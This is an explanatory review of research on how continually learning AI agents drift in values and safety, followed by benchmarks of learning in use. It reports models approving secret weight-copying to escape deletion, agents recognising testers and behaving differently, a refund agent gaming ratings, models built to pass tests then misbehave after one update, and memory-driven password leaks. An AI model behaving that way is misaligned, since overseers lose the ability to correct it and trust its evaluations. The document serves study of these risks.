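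The LessWrong post acknowledges that not every job makes an agent behave worse. Customers also complain about errors, and an agent that learns from complaints may become more careful. But developers can't easily predict which jobs will do harm, because models generalise from their training in unexpected ways. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on something narrowly bad, such as incorrect medical advice, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. An agent that learns one bad habit at work might therefore develop others that its job never rewarded.

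### Reflection on values

An agent's values could also change because it thinks about them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for when an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Utilitarians, for example, start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare. The result can be admirable, as when someone extends moral concern to animals, or horrifying, as when someone concludes that killing everyone would be a good way to end suffering.

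The LessWrong post suggests four things that might prompt an agent to reconsider its values:

- Its goals conflict, as when being helpful would require being dishonest, and it ranks one above the other.
- Its developer asks it to reflect. Anthropic's constitution for Claude expresses the hope that Claude will examine its core values and find that it endorses them.
- It faces a situation in which nobody has clear preferences, so it has to work out what people would want.
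- It changes its mind about what exists. The philosopher Derek Parfit came to believe that personal identity is nothing over and above psychological continuity, and concluded that caring greatly about one's own future while being indifferent to other people's makes no sense. An AI that valued conscious welfare and then decided that consciousness was an illusion would face a similar upheaval.

Such reflection matters more in an agent with persistent memory, which can start from its conclusions the next day.

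One objection is that an agent can think hard about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. According to the post, planning involves questioning subgoals, so a capable agent will at least have the habit of questioning. This falls well short of showing that the agent would question its highest aims. The post acknowledges that several researchers disagree, and it relies here on arguments and human examples rather than experiments on AI.

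### Tests that expire

A government institute that tests a model before release assumes that users will get the model it tested. If the model learns in use, it keeps changing after the test. The Oxford initiative concludes that a safety report on such a model becomes less reliable over time. It also points out that the model's "safety weights" and "capability weights" are not separate, so learning a new skill can overwrite what the model learned about refusing requests.

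Agents that learn only through memory raise a similar problem. A tester can fill an agent's memory with invented notes, but imitating months of real work is much harder, since notes lead to decisions and the results of those decisions lead to new notes.

Testing the agent repeatedly during use would help, but it is expensive, and the agent may learn from the tests. The AI researcher Stephanie Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, warns that models could overfit to evaluations that run continually, doing well on those tests without behaving well elsewhere. The Oxford initiative similarly imagines CodeBot learning to recognise a tester's formal, systematic questions and becoming more cautious when it sees them.

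Even a test run just before an update may reveal little about how a model will behave after it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes models built to behave well until somebody updates them. After a single training step on harmless data, one of the safety scores of a version of Llama 3.2 built this way fell from 1.00 to 0.03, while the ordinary version stayed at 0.98. The experiment shows that a model can pass every test of its answers and still be one training step from misbehaving, but it doesn't show that models get into this state by accident.

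Some developers filter dangerous material out of a model's original training data. They would lose this protection too, because an agent that learns in use can pick up the same material later. A malicious user could also supply the material one harmless-looking piece at a time.

### Limits and legibility

The danger depends on two properties of the updates, both of which are matters of degree. In the LessWrong post's terms, updates are bounded if something limits how far they can take an agent from the version the developer tested, and unbounded otherwise. They are legible if people can read what the agent has learned, and inscrutable if they can't.

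| | Readable | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | A short file of notes that the operator can wipe | A small adapter that the operator keeps close to the released model |
| Unbounded | A growing collection of notes, skills and code that the agent writes for itself | Weights that keep changing without limit |

According to the post, the bottom-right corner is by far the most dangerous. In the top-left corner, a supervisor can look for worrying notes and return the agent to its released state. The post says companies are somewhat unlikely to release unbounded, unreadable learners to the public, but some might use them internally for hard research. Open-source developers might release them anyway, and if such agents were much more capable, other companies would feel pressure to follow. The researcher Steven Byrnes argues that inventing whole new fields, as people have done since prehistory,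 would require changes to the weights, because no collection of notes could hold that much new and interconnected knowledge.

The Oxford initiative doesn't count memory as continual learning, because an operator can delete a harmful document, whereas removing a harmful pattern from the weights is "brain surgery". Memory is easier to repair than weights, but experiments show that memory alone can change an agent's behaviour a great deal.

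### Agents that get worse as they improve

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests how safety changes when agents improve themselves through their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps they follow). In the memory test, a coding agent worked through a set of programming problems three times and wrote down strategies that helped. The researchers then gave it harmful coding requests, with the strategies in its context window. In the workflow test, a program spent 20 rounds rearranging another agent's steps to raise its coding score. The table also gives the results after the researchers added a short instruction as a fix.

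| Change | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Attack succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, made three attempts at each task and then combined them, favouring the most detailed. For a harmful request, the most detailed attempt was often the most harmful. The memory result is harder to interpret, because the agent started with no strategies in its context window and ended with a batch of them. Some of the effect may come from putting any text about coding before the request, regardless of what the agent had learned.

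Drift can be gradual or sudden. When Shao and colleagues had models train themselves on coding tasks for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually. By contrast, a customer service agent with a memory behaved steadily for dozens of rounds and then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then started treating refunds as the way to get high ratings.

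In another test, the researchers wrote the memories themselves. They made up 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a shortcut had worked well in the past but was wrong for the new request. In one, a medical agent whose soothing replies had earned good feedback told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took actions that harmed users or others in more than 60% of cases with the memories and in none without them. Because the researchers designed the cases to cause this mistake, the result shows that agents can make it but not how often they would in real work.

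Agents also wrote unsafe tools for their own use. In an average of 65.5% of test cases across eight models, the agent either reused a vulnerable tool it had written or used a sound one without the necessary checks. Such tests measure carelessness more than any change in the agent's aims.

### Separating memory from circumstances

An agent may misbehave more over time because its work has become harder. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on a mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations accumulated over the months, even for an agent without memory, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive as the company approached its collapse.

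They therefore held the test questions fixed and varied only the memory. They let an agent process the first ℓ messages in a stream, froze its memory and asked it a fixed set of 40 harmless questions. Then they put the same questions to the same model without any memory. The measure is

$$q(\ell) = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{x} U(x,\ell)$$

where U is 1 if the answer to question x is unsafe with memory, safe without it, and unsafe because of something in the memory. Otherwise U is 0.

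For most of the eight memory designs, q rose as ℓ grew. In two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar's office, q reached 0.3 to 0.5 for designs that searched widely through old material and mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 for one that kept only recent messages. Shuffling the messages changed some of the curves but didn't remove the trend, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order. Al-Tawaha and colleagues had picked questions that caused trouble in a trial run, so these rates are far above what an ordinary user would see. Randomly chosen questions showed the same trend at lower rates.

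Summaries caused some of the failures. One agent condensed two emails about severance pay, one offering £15,000 and the other £25,000, into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000.

The researchers also tested agents that work directly on a user's computer. Each agent followed a note it had written earlier for a routine task, and the note led it to handle passwords unsafely. The researchers varied only the amount of unrelated, harmless text around the note. In all seven combinations of model and software, agents leaked more passwords when there was more text, and no agent pointed out the problem. Al-Tawaha and colleagues think the extra text drew the agents' attention away from safety instructions and made working near passwords look normal.

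Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, found that a remembered preference can also affect tasks it has nothing to do with. If an agent has noted that its user is impatient or careful with money, it may choose worse settings for a tool where speed or cost shouldn't matter. Across 105 scenarios and eight models, such memories degraded the settings in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The researchers refined the scenarios to bring out the effect, so these too are stress-test rates.

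These experiments measured real changes in behavior, but they give little reason to think the agents had acquired new goals. A leaked password does harm whatever the motive. Still, an agent that leaks it because it followed a bad note is much easier to correct than one that wants to leak it.

### When a new fact changes more than one belief

Training on new facts may come closer to changing an agent's character. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels, from slightly wrong to absurd, and asked the trained model unrelated questions. After training on the mildest mathematical errors, the model gave misaligned answers 4% of the time. This rose to more than 60% after training on the worst errors, although the model's general abilities had hardly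 declined.

Their second experiment resembles continual learning more closely. They took 12 facts from recent news that the model already knew and trained it on a false version of one fact at a time, in two ways. In one, the training answers came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. In the other, they came from a model given a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. They then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate how strongly the trained model still represented the true fact.

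The more the model still "believed" the truth while asserting the opposite, the more misaligned it became, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The coherent story caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the inconsistency causes the misalignment, as if the model were learning to be a liar. If they are right, a true update could also cause misalignment when it contradicts what the model already believes. But they did not test events after the model's training ended, which are mostly what a working agent would learn about.

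Screening the data would not have helped. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of the false-fact datasets, because nothing in them was harmful to read.

Another 2026 experiment, in *learning new facts can change llm behaviour*, tested the effect of learning a fact with obvious moral implications. The experimenter trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 invented documents reporting that researchers in 2027 had found the most advanced AI systems to be moral persons. The model then answered questions about an AI that had stolen from its user because it resented unpaid work. The share of answers that sided with the AI rose from almost zero to 38%. In interviews about AI welfare, the model called itself a moral person, although the documents covered only 11 other systems. In one interview it also approved of secretly copying its own weights to escape deletion.

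Its behaviour changed much less in workplace scenarios. In five of them, including one about shutting the model down and one about deleting another AI, it acted much as it had before training. In a sixth, a tool-use fault obscured the result. This is evidence against the idea that one new belief will reorganise an agent's values, at least for a model of this size tested in about five conversations per scenario. Putting the same information in the prompt increased sympathy for the AI more than training did, so an agent with fixed weights could change in the same way by reading a note.

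Models can also apply a newly learned fact in unrelated contexts. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* reports this in tests on 1,320 texts. The researchers could predict how strongly a text would have this effect from how improbable the model had found the text's key words before training on it.

### Simulated drift and noisy measurements

All of these researchers observed the behavior of actual models, though none followed agents working for real customers over months. Some widely cited claims about drift have a weaker basis. *Agent Drift* (2026), which describes conduct getting worse over long interactions without any change to the weights, relies on simulation. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, discusses a mathematical model by Lam and colleagues that treats drift as diffusion. It predicts that an agent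 diverges noticeably after about 1,000 interactions, which is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Such a model can't establish that agents drift in the way it assumes, only what would follow if they did.

Small changes are also hard to measure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) discusses how to interpret a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, or from four answers in 1,000 to nine. The difference could come from chance or from the judge, which is usually a language model. One safeguard is a null test, in which researchers compare two samples from the same unchanged model and check that the difference is zero.

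### Holding drift back

Some of the ways developers can limit drift come from continual learning itself. If an agent keeps its memories in ordinary language, supervisors can check what it knows as well as what it does. If an update turns out badly, they can retrain the agent quickly instead of waiting for the next model generation. The LessWrong post lists both as benefits of continual learning. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI systems trained by trial and error should keep learning after release, also denies that a fixed system is the safe choice. As the world changes, such a system either gets worse at its job or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. This is a fair objection to stopping all learning, but it doesn't show that an agent will learn the right lessons.

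Reading the memory can also miss problems, because the notes that led agents to leak passwords described ordinary tasks and a reviewer could easily have passed them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues had more success checking memories at retrieval, when a monitor can see both the request and the notes the agent is about to use. Their monitor caught 97% and 98% of violations in the two workplaces before the agent answered, though it also raised many false alarms.

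Retraining undoes some of the damage. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models rated their own misalignment at 0.043 on average before harmful training, 0.525 after it, and 0.187 after being retrained to behave well. If these ratings are accurate, retraining reversed about 70% of the rise. Shao and colleagues had less success with a model that had trained itself. Extra safety training raised its share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. The LessWrong post suggests repeating such training regularly, and mentions a protocol from Jackson and colleagues in which a model gets a little character training every day before it resumes its tasks.

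Regular retraining would work best if good character carried over to situations the training didn't cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found some evidence that it can. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misconduct fell to about zero in a test with fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on the earlier documents.

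OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is less encouraging. It reports that a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did about as well in realistic tests as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. If good lessons fade or stay narrow, though, some bad ones will too, which limits the danger. The documents about bad behaviour did make the model worse on questions close to their subject, but the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning.

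The Oxford initiative proposes rules that don't depend on how well character generalises:

- Drift bounds would keep an agent within a measurable distance of the version that testers examined, and trigger new tests if it went further.
- Update logs would record what the agent learned and when.
- Separate components would hold safety behaviour in a stable part of the system and new learning in a changeable part.
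- Continuous certification would replace one-time approval with monitoring by regulators.

None of these is ready for use, as the initiative acknowledges. A drift bound, for example, needs a measure of distance, and the obvious candidates can mislead. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* suggests comparing embeddings of an agent's memory and a trusted record. But "always run the check" and "never run the check" differ by only one word, so their embeddings may be close together.

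Chan suggests testing for consistency, which would still work when the right answer changes over time. Traffic laws may differ between 2025 and 2030, but in either year a self-driving car should obey them the same way by day and by night. A tester can check this without knowing the current law. Similarly, a tester could check whether an agent treats equivalent requests from two customers alike, whatever it has learned.

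### Whether drift has a direction

Defenders of the Darwinian argument can reply that agents learning separately need not all change in the same way. Suppose 10,000 agents each skip 20% of their checks, and each agent's skip rate moves up or down at random by one percentage point a month. After a year, a typical agent is about 3.5 points from where it started, but the fleet's average has moved by only a few hundredths of a point. Selective copying can turn this scatter into a trend, as it did when an operator repeatedly copied the careless half of a fleet.

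But some agents can drift far even if the average doesn't change. In this example, about 32 of the 10,000 agents will be at least 10 points sloppier after one year, and about 320 after two. If one badly drifted agent can do serious harm, the fleet can be dangerous without any overall trend.

Drift can also have a direction without any copying, because separate agents often learn under similar pressures. Every copy of CodeBot, for example, meets users who object to refusals and push it in the same direction. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports all increased the same three traits most: dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism. They also cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice changed internally in nearly the same direction. In the Price equation, this shared push belongs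 to the second term.

How much a model drifts depends partly on how it is trained. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured 15 aspects of alignment as models trained on new tasks, and some shifted much more than others. Training on example answers caused the most drift, while reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers caused much less.

So the choice of learning method matters, and selection can act on it too. Al-Tawaha and colleagues expect wide searches and summaries to make an agent's memory more useful, but these features were also associated with the steepest rise in violations. If companies keep the memory designs that customers find most useful, they may select the ones that drift most.

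## How much AI systems now change while running

Drift and selection among learned habits both matter more if agents change a lot while running. In 2026, several groups tried to measure how much agents learn in use, mostly by checking whether their work improves with practice. Developers also released new models very quickly that year, which changes the agents that run on them.

### Two forecasts

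One forecast is that most change will move into deployed agents because learning on the job is so valuable. A model that has never seen a company's software or customers makes avoidable mistakes, and its developer can't train it in advance on information that only the company has. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) that a system that could learn unfamiliar tasks in use might start badly at a valuable job and still become good at it. Such learning could come from better memory or from regular updates to the weights. Steven Byrnes argues that notes can't hold a whole new field of knowledge, which favours updating the weights.

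The rival forecast is that developers will keep making most changes centrally, by training a new model and releasing it to everyone. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. If a better model is usually a few weeks away, a company has less reason to build expensive systems for teaching the current one. Retraining a large language model after every session would also cost far too much, and fine-tuning it on a few recent interactions erodes its general abilities, as Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* Developers can also fix many weaknesses in the next model. Epoch AI thinks that focused training would plausibly improve models at the board game it uses as a test, and that companies hadn't made this a priority.

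The release dates support the second forecast less than they seem to. Developers often sell several models of different sizes at the same time, so four releases do not mean four replacements, and some customers stay with an older model. The cost argument also applies only to weights. Chen and colleagues use it to explain why many researchers instead update the scaffold and its stored text, which costs little and takes effect immediately. Models can therefore change quickly while memories grow, and the forecasts disagree mainly about which contributes more.

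### What products change

Agents for coding and office work rely heavily on memory. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork save memories and skills through predefined procedures, and the agents choose some of what to keep. Claude Code has an instruction file. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an experimental option to Codex that lets the model search earlier messages and tool results when its notes leave something out. The company planned to turn this on by default within weeks.

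Notes of this kind usually belong to one user or one project, so agents that share a model can come to behave differently. Weight updates from live use tend to change all the agents together. Cursor, for example, has updated its Composer model as often as every five hours, and all its customers are offered the same model. The CLaaS prototype suggests that each customer could have separate weights instead.

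Supporters of either forecast could cite Composer as an example. Customers see an agent that changes during use, partly because of that use, but Cursor sees a series of small central releases. For the Darwinian argument, it matters more that every customer gets the same update. Even if these updates add up to a large change, they create no differences between customers' agents for selection to act on, whereas one customer's notes do.

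### Learning over a sequence of tasks

Most benchmarks score unrelated tasks one at a time, so a system that learns nothing along the way can still come first. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six sequences of related tasks in which earlier work should make later work easier. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer, so remembering how the database works helps. Halfway through, the tables get new names, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

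The other sequences involve resolving issues in one codebase, mapping radio signals, estimating how long patients survive, forecasting furniture sales, and playing poker against an opponent with a predictable weakness. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

Asawa and colleagues ran each system with its accumulated experience and again with a reset before every task. They then calculated the gain as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

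$$\text{gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

Here r̄ is the average score with or without experience, and r_max is the highest possible score. If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, it has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The best system in the paper also gained about 25% of what was possible.

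The table compares the gains in the paper with those on the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page in late November 2026. "Full history" means plain in-context learning, in which the whole history stays in the context window. With a notepad, the model rewrites its own notes. Mem0 extracts facts automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE keeps a playbook that it updates after each task.

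| System | Model | Gain, paper | Gain, leaderboard | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 19.5% | $50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
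| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 15.5% | $8 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 3.6% | $15 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems. This holds for the best overall scores but is less clear for the gains from experience. With GPT-5.4, Mem0's gain was about the same as the full history's in the paper and larger on the leaderboard. Mem0 still scored lower overall because it did worse without experience. Small differences in the table mean little, because the margins of error are wide (about nine points either way for GPT-5.4 with its full history) and the notepad's gain with GPT-5.4 doubled between the paper and the leaderboard.

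The systems also failed in different ways. Asawa and colleagues compared each system's gain on the first task after a change, when it had to rely on older lessons, with its gain on the tasks that followed. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried lessons across a change best but adapted less well afterwards. Systems with the full history adapted quickly, though GPT-5.4 carried over almost nothing. Many agents held on to early mistakes even when the feedback contradicted them. The systems learned hardly anything in the patient-survival sequence, although the experts had judged the underlying pattern learnable.

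The success of keeping the full history is weak evidence about persistent memory. The method works because the conversation never ends, and the longest sequence had only 120 tasks. An agent that works for months would run out of space for its history.

These results also cover only models from early 2026. In late November, the leaderboard still listed the original 12 systems, none of which used a model newer than Opus 4.7, released in April. Later models learn faster within a session. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a model masters unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on the test. Such a model could probably learn a database's quirks within a few questions.

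### Saving lessons for later

Memory does better when the comparison is with an agent that keeps nothing. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models in ten combinations of scaffold and memory over 346 rounds. For every model, each combination with memory outperformed the same scaffold without it. Adding a specialised memory system to a scaffold's own notes was less reliable, and lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. Eight of those 11 involved Hermes, a scaffold whose own notes and skills are strong. These results are consistent with Continual Learning Bench. Saved notes are better than nothing, but it is hard to improve on the complete record while it still fits in the context window.

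An agent may also apply a lesson where it doesn't belong. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, had a coding agent repair software over 12 rounds in which several kinds of task kept coming back. The agent saved a new skill only if it passed a test. When the agent looked only at skills from the same kind of task, its average performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.063 higher than when it used one memory for everything, and 0.055 higher than that of an agent that never updated its memory. The agent with one shared memory therefore did slightly worse than the agent that never updated its memory, even though every skill in the shared memory had passed a test.

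*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work. Each of its 120 tasks, drawn from 89 professional roles, has five assignments, and an agent must pass one to unlock the next. In one task, a chip engineer's assistant first lists the bug fixes missing from an old processor design, then uses the list to diagnose a fault, adapt the fixes, check their security and write a notice for customers. The agents kept their memories and skills from one task to the next, while the models' weights stayed fixed.

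The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the assignments when it had one attempt at each. It passed 47.7% in a separate run where it could try again after a hint about which part of its work had failed. The median improvement across 17 systems was 5.3 percentage points. A second attempt would also help an agent with no memory, so this improvement isn't necessarily a benefit of learning. *Continual Learning Exam* proposes a comparison with agents that reset before each task, which would isolate what agents carry from task to task, but the published results don't include one.

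The pass rates are equally hard to interpret. With the second attempt, the median system passed the first assignment in 62.5% of tasks and completed all five in 8.3%. If it had passed each assignment 62.5% of the time, regardless of experience, it would have completed about 9.5% of the tasks. An agent that learned nothing could therefore have shown much the same decline. But the later assignments are harder, so a system could also have learned without its pass rate rising.

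The choice of scaffold mattered more than the hint. With the same six models and a second attempt, agents passed an average of 28.2% of assignments on Hermes and 16.8% on another scaffold, OpenClaw. Some of that gap may reflect how well each scaffold saves and reuses lessons, but much of it could come from how it handles files or tools. Switching scaffolds can therefore change a company's agents more, and faster, than learning would.

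Other benchmarks try to control more carefully what an agent has the chance to learn. In *AgentCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues object that most earlier tests concentrate on recall from long conversations or documents. They want to know whether experience makes an agent better at new tasks, and whether the agent can ignore irrelevant experience. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), AgentCL tests this with controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks, some of which combine what the agent learned in earlier ones. *Continual AutoResearch* applies a similar idea to agents that run machine learning experiments, and measures whether earlier projects change where an agent starts, what it explores and how well it finishes.

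### When the work changes

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues compared three ways for an agent built on Gemini 3.6 Flash to learn from whether it had succeeded or failed at each task. The agent worked through tasks in blocks of 50. The kind of task changed between blocks without warning, for example from questions about one database to questions about another. After each block, the researchers tested the agent on every kind of task in the sequence, including kinds it had not yet seen.

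The table gives averages over four sequences, in percentage points. The starting agent solved about 62% of the test tasks.

| Method | What the agent changes | Final gain | Gain on each kind of task right after practising it | Loss while working on other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | A section of its instructions | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| ReasoningBank | A store of lessons, from which it retrieves one per task | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
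| Meta-Harness | Its instructions, memory, skill files and code | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

GEPA learned the most and also lost the most. Its instructions apply to every task, so a rule that helps with databases also affects unrelated tasks. Each new block also leaves less space for older lessons. In one sequence, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice from 3,386 characters to 1,034 when a new kind of work arrived. The agent had been four points better than its starting version on one of the databases, but it had lost that lead by the end of the sequence.

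ReasoningBank adds lessons to a store without rewriting old ones. This protected the old lessons when subjects were very different, but the method had trouble when similar requests called for opposite responses. In one block of requests, users left out necessary details and the agent had to ask for them. In the next, users supplied everything and the agent lost marks for unnecessary questions. The requests looked almost the same, so by the end the agent retrieved a lesson from the wrong block in about half the cases. ReasoningBank's gain on the first kind of request fell from 12.5 points to 4.5.

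These losses resemble catastrophic forgetting, although the weights never changed. Storing what an agent learns outside its weights means each update takes less computation, but the agent still has to select which old lessons to keep and when to apply them.

Updating the weights works better for some kinds of change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on the small model Qwen3-8B and found that the best one depended on what had changed. The methods covered prompt rewriting, supervised training, reinforcement learning and ways of compressing the context.

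- With new subjects, the model practised tool use, then financial questions, then biology. GEPA improved by almost 40% on the financial questions and lost nearly all of it during biology. A form of self-distillation, in which the previous version of the model acts as the teacher, was the only method to finish at or above its starting level in all three subjects.
- With new facts, the model had to learn what had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 without losing the rest of its knowledge. GEPA learned the most changed facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation did worse, falling from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning struck the best balance.
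- With slow trends, the model read company reports from 2015 to 2020, year by year, and predicted whether the share price would rise in the following month. Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on later years, whereas prompt rewriting and reinforcement learning got worse. All the reports are older than the model, however, so it may already have known some of the outcomes.

In-place test-time training, which resets after every input, stayed close to the untrained model in all three cases.

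Another test used sequences of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A written playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success on three-step sequences from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training raised the smaller Qwen3-8B from zero to 40.0% on the same sequences, but the training examples came from a stronger model, which makes this more like a developer training a model before release than an agent learning from its own work.

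*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompt-based methods are insufficient for most kinds of change. This supports the version of the first forecast that relies on weight updates, but less strongly than it seems to, because both this study and the CLaaS experiment, in which training also beat notes, used Qwen3-8B. A model that small may be bad at writing and following notes, and Chen and colleagues found modest overall gains from written lessons with Gemini 3.6 Flash. Comparing training with notes on a leading model would be much more informative.

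### Experience compared with a newer model

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* offers the most direct comparison between learning in use and replacing the model. A model plays the opening part of an obscure card game ten times and can keep notes. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two playthroughs. To measure learning, Epoch AI subtracts the model's score from a separate run with only two playthroughs.

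In July 2026, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no progress over 30 playthroughs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored somewhat higher than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but they were already better at the start. The previous year's improvement on this test therefore came entirely from new models rather than from experience.

The agents made poor use of their practice. Players build a deck of cards before each game, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Yet each model used a single type of deck in at least half of its practice games. An outside audit found that the agents' notes were full of anecdotes and contained unresolved contradictions. Better notes would not have solved everything. When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, although a later, more explicit guide helped more.

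By October this had changed. Epoch AI reported that, in one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models completed two to three more. More capable models also took better notes.

The jump between models appeared larger still. In July and August, Epoch AI paid human players a bonus for completing ten objectives, a result it described as better than AI. According to Epoch AI's October 2026 update, GPT-6 Astra then completed all 21 objectives in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Earlier models had used the card without discovering its full potential. Epoch AI has since banned the card because the test was meant to measure more than whether a model can find one trick. Each of Astra's attempts also included eight practice games, which may explain some of the jump.

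This makes it hard to divide the improvement between the new model and its experience. Suppose an old model completes six objectives however often it plays, while its successor completes nine with two playthroughs and 14 with ten. Of the eight additional objectives, three come from the new model without extra practice. The other five come from practice while the agent is running, but they also depend on the developer having released a better model, because the old model would have gained nothing from the same practice.

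If this pattern is common, fast releases will not stop systems from changing while they run. Each new model may learn more in use than the one before, which is a problem for the second forecast. But the evidence is mixed. In Continual Learning Bench, Opus 4.7 gained less from experience than Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. These models predate the improvement that Epoch AI saw in autumn.

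*Continual Learning Exam* allows a rougher comparison. With one attempt per assignment, Claude Sonnet 5 passed 27.0% and Opus 5 passed 42.2%. With hints and a second attempt, Sonnet 5 reached 40.2%, which closed most of the gap. So for some jobs, feedback can improve results nearly as much as using a stronger model. But Opus 5 is a larger model of the same generation, and Sonnet 5's improvement may have come from help with the current assignment rather than anything it retained.

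### Changes that the scores miss

All of these tests measure ability. An agent's behavior can change a great deal without its work improving much, as happened to Meta-Harness in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. At first, the agent asked for missing details in about 5% of the cases where it should have. After a block of requests with missing details, it asked in 60.8%. After the next block, in which asking questions lowered its score, the rate fell to 8.5%. The agent's average score rose by only 0.8 points over the whole sequence, so someone who saw only the scores would conclude that it had hardly changed.

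Asking before acting is partly a skill, but it also affects how much control users have. None of these benchmarks is designed to measure whether an agent becomes less honest or more willing to break rules. The drift experiments did look for such changes, and in some of them a memory of ordinary work was enough to cause one. Low learning scores therefore don't show that an agent's conduct is stable. Some learning is also harmless, such as learning where a database stores its prices.

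The size of the gains is also a poor guide to ordinary use. Asawa and colleagues chose problems that a model could not have met in training, so there was more to learn than in many jobs. That would make the gains larger than in ordinary use. But their sequences were short, which would make the gains smaller, since an agent that serves one customer for a year has far more time to pick up habits. Nobody has measured either effect in a deployed product. A gain of 25% does not mean that a quarter of all change now happens inside running systems.

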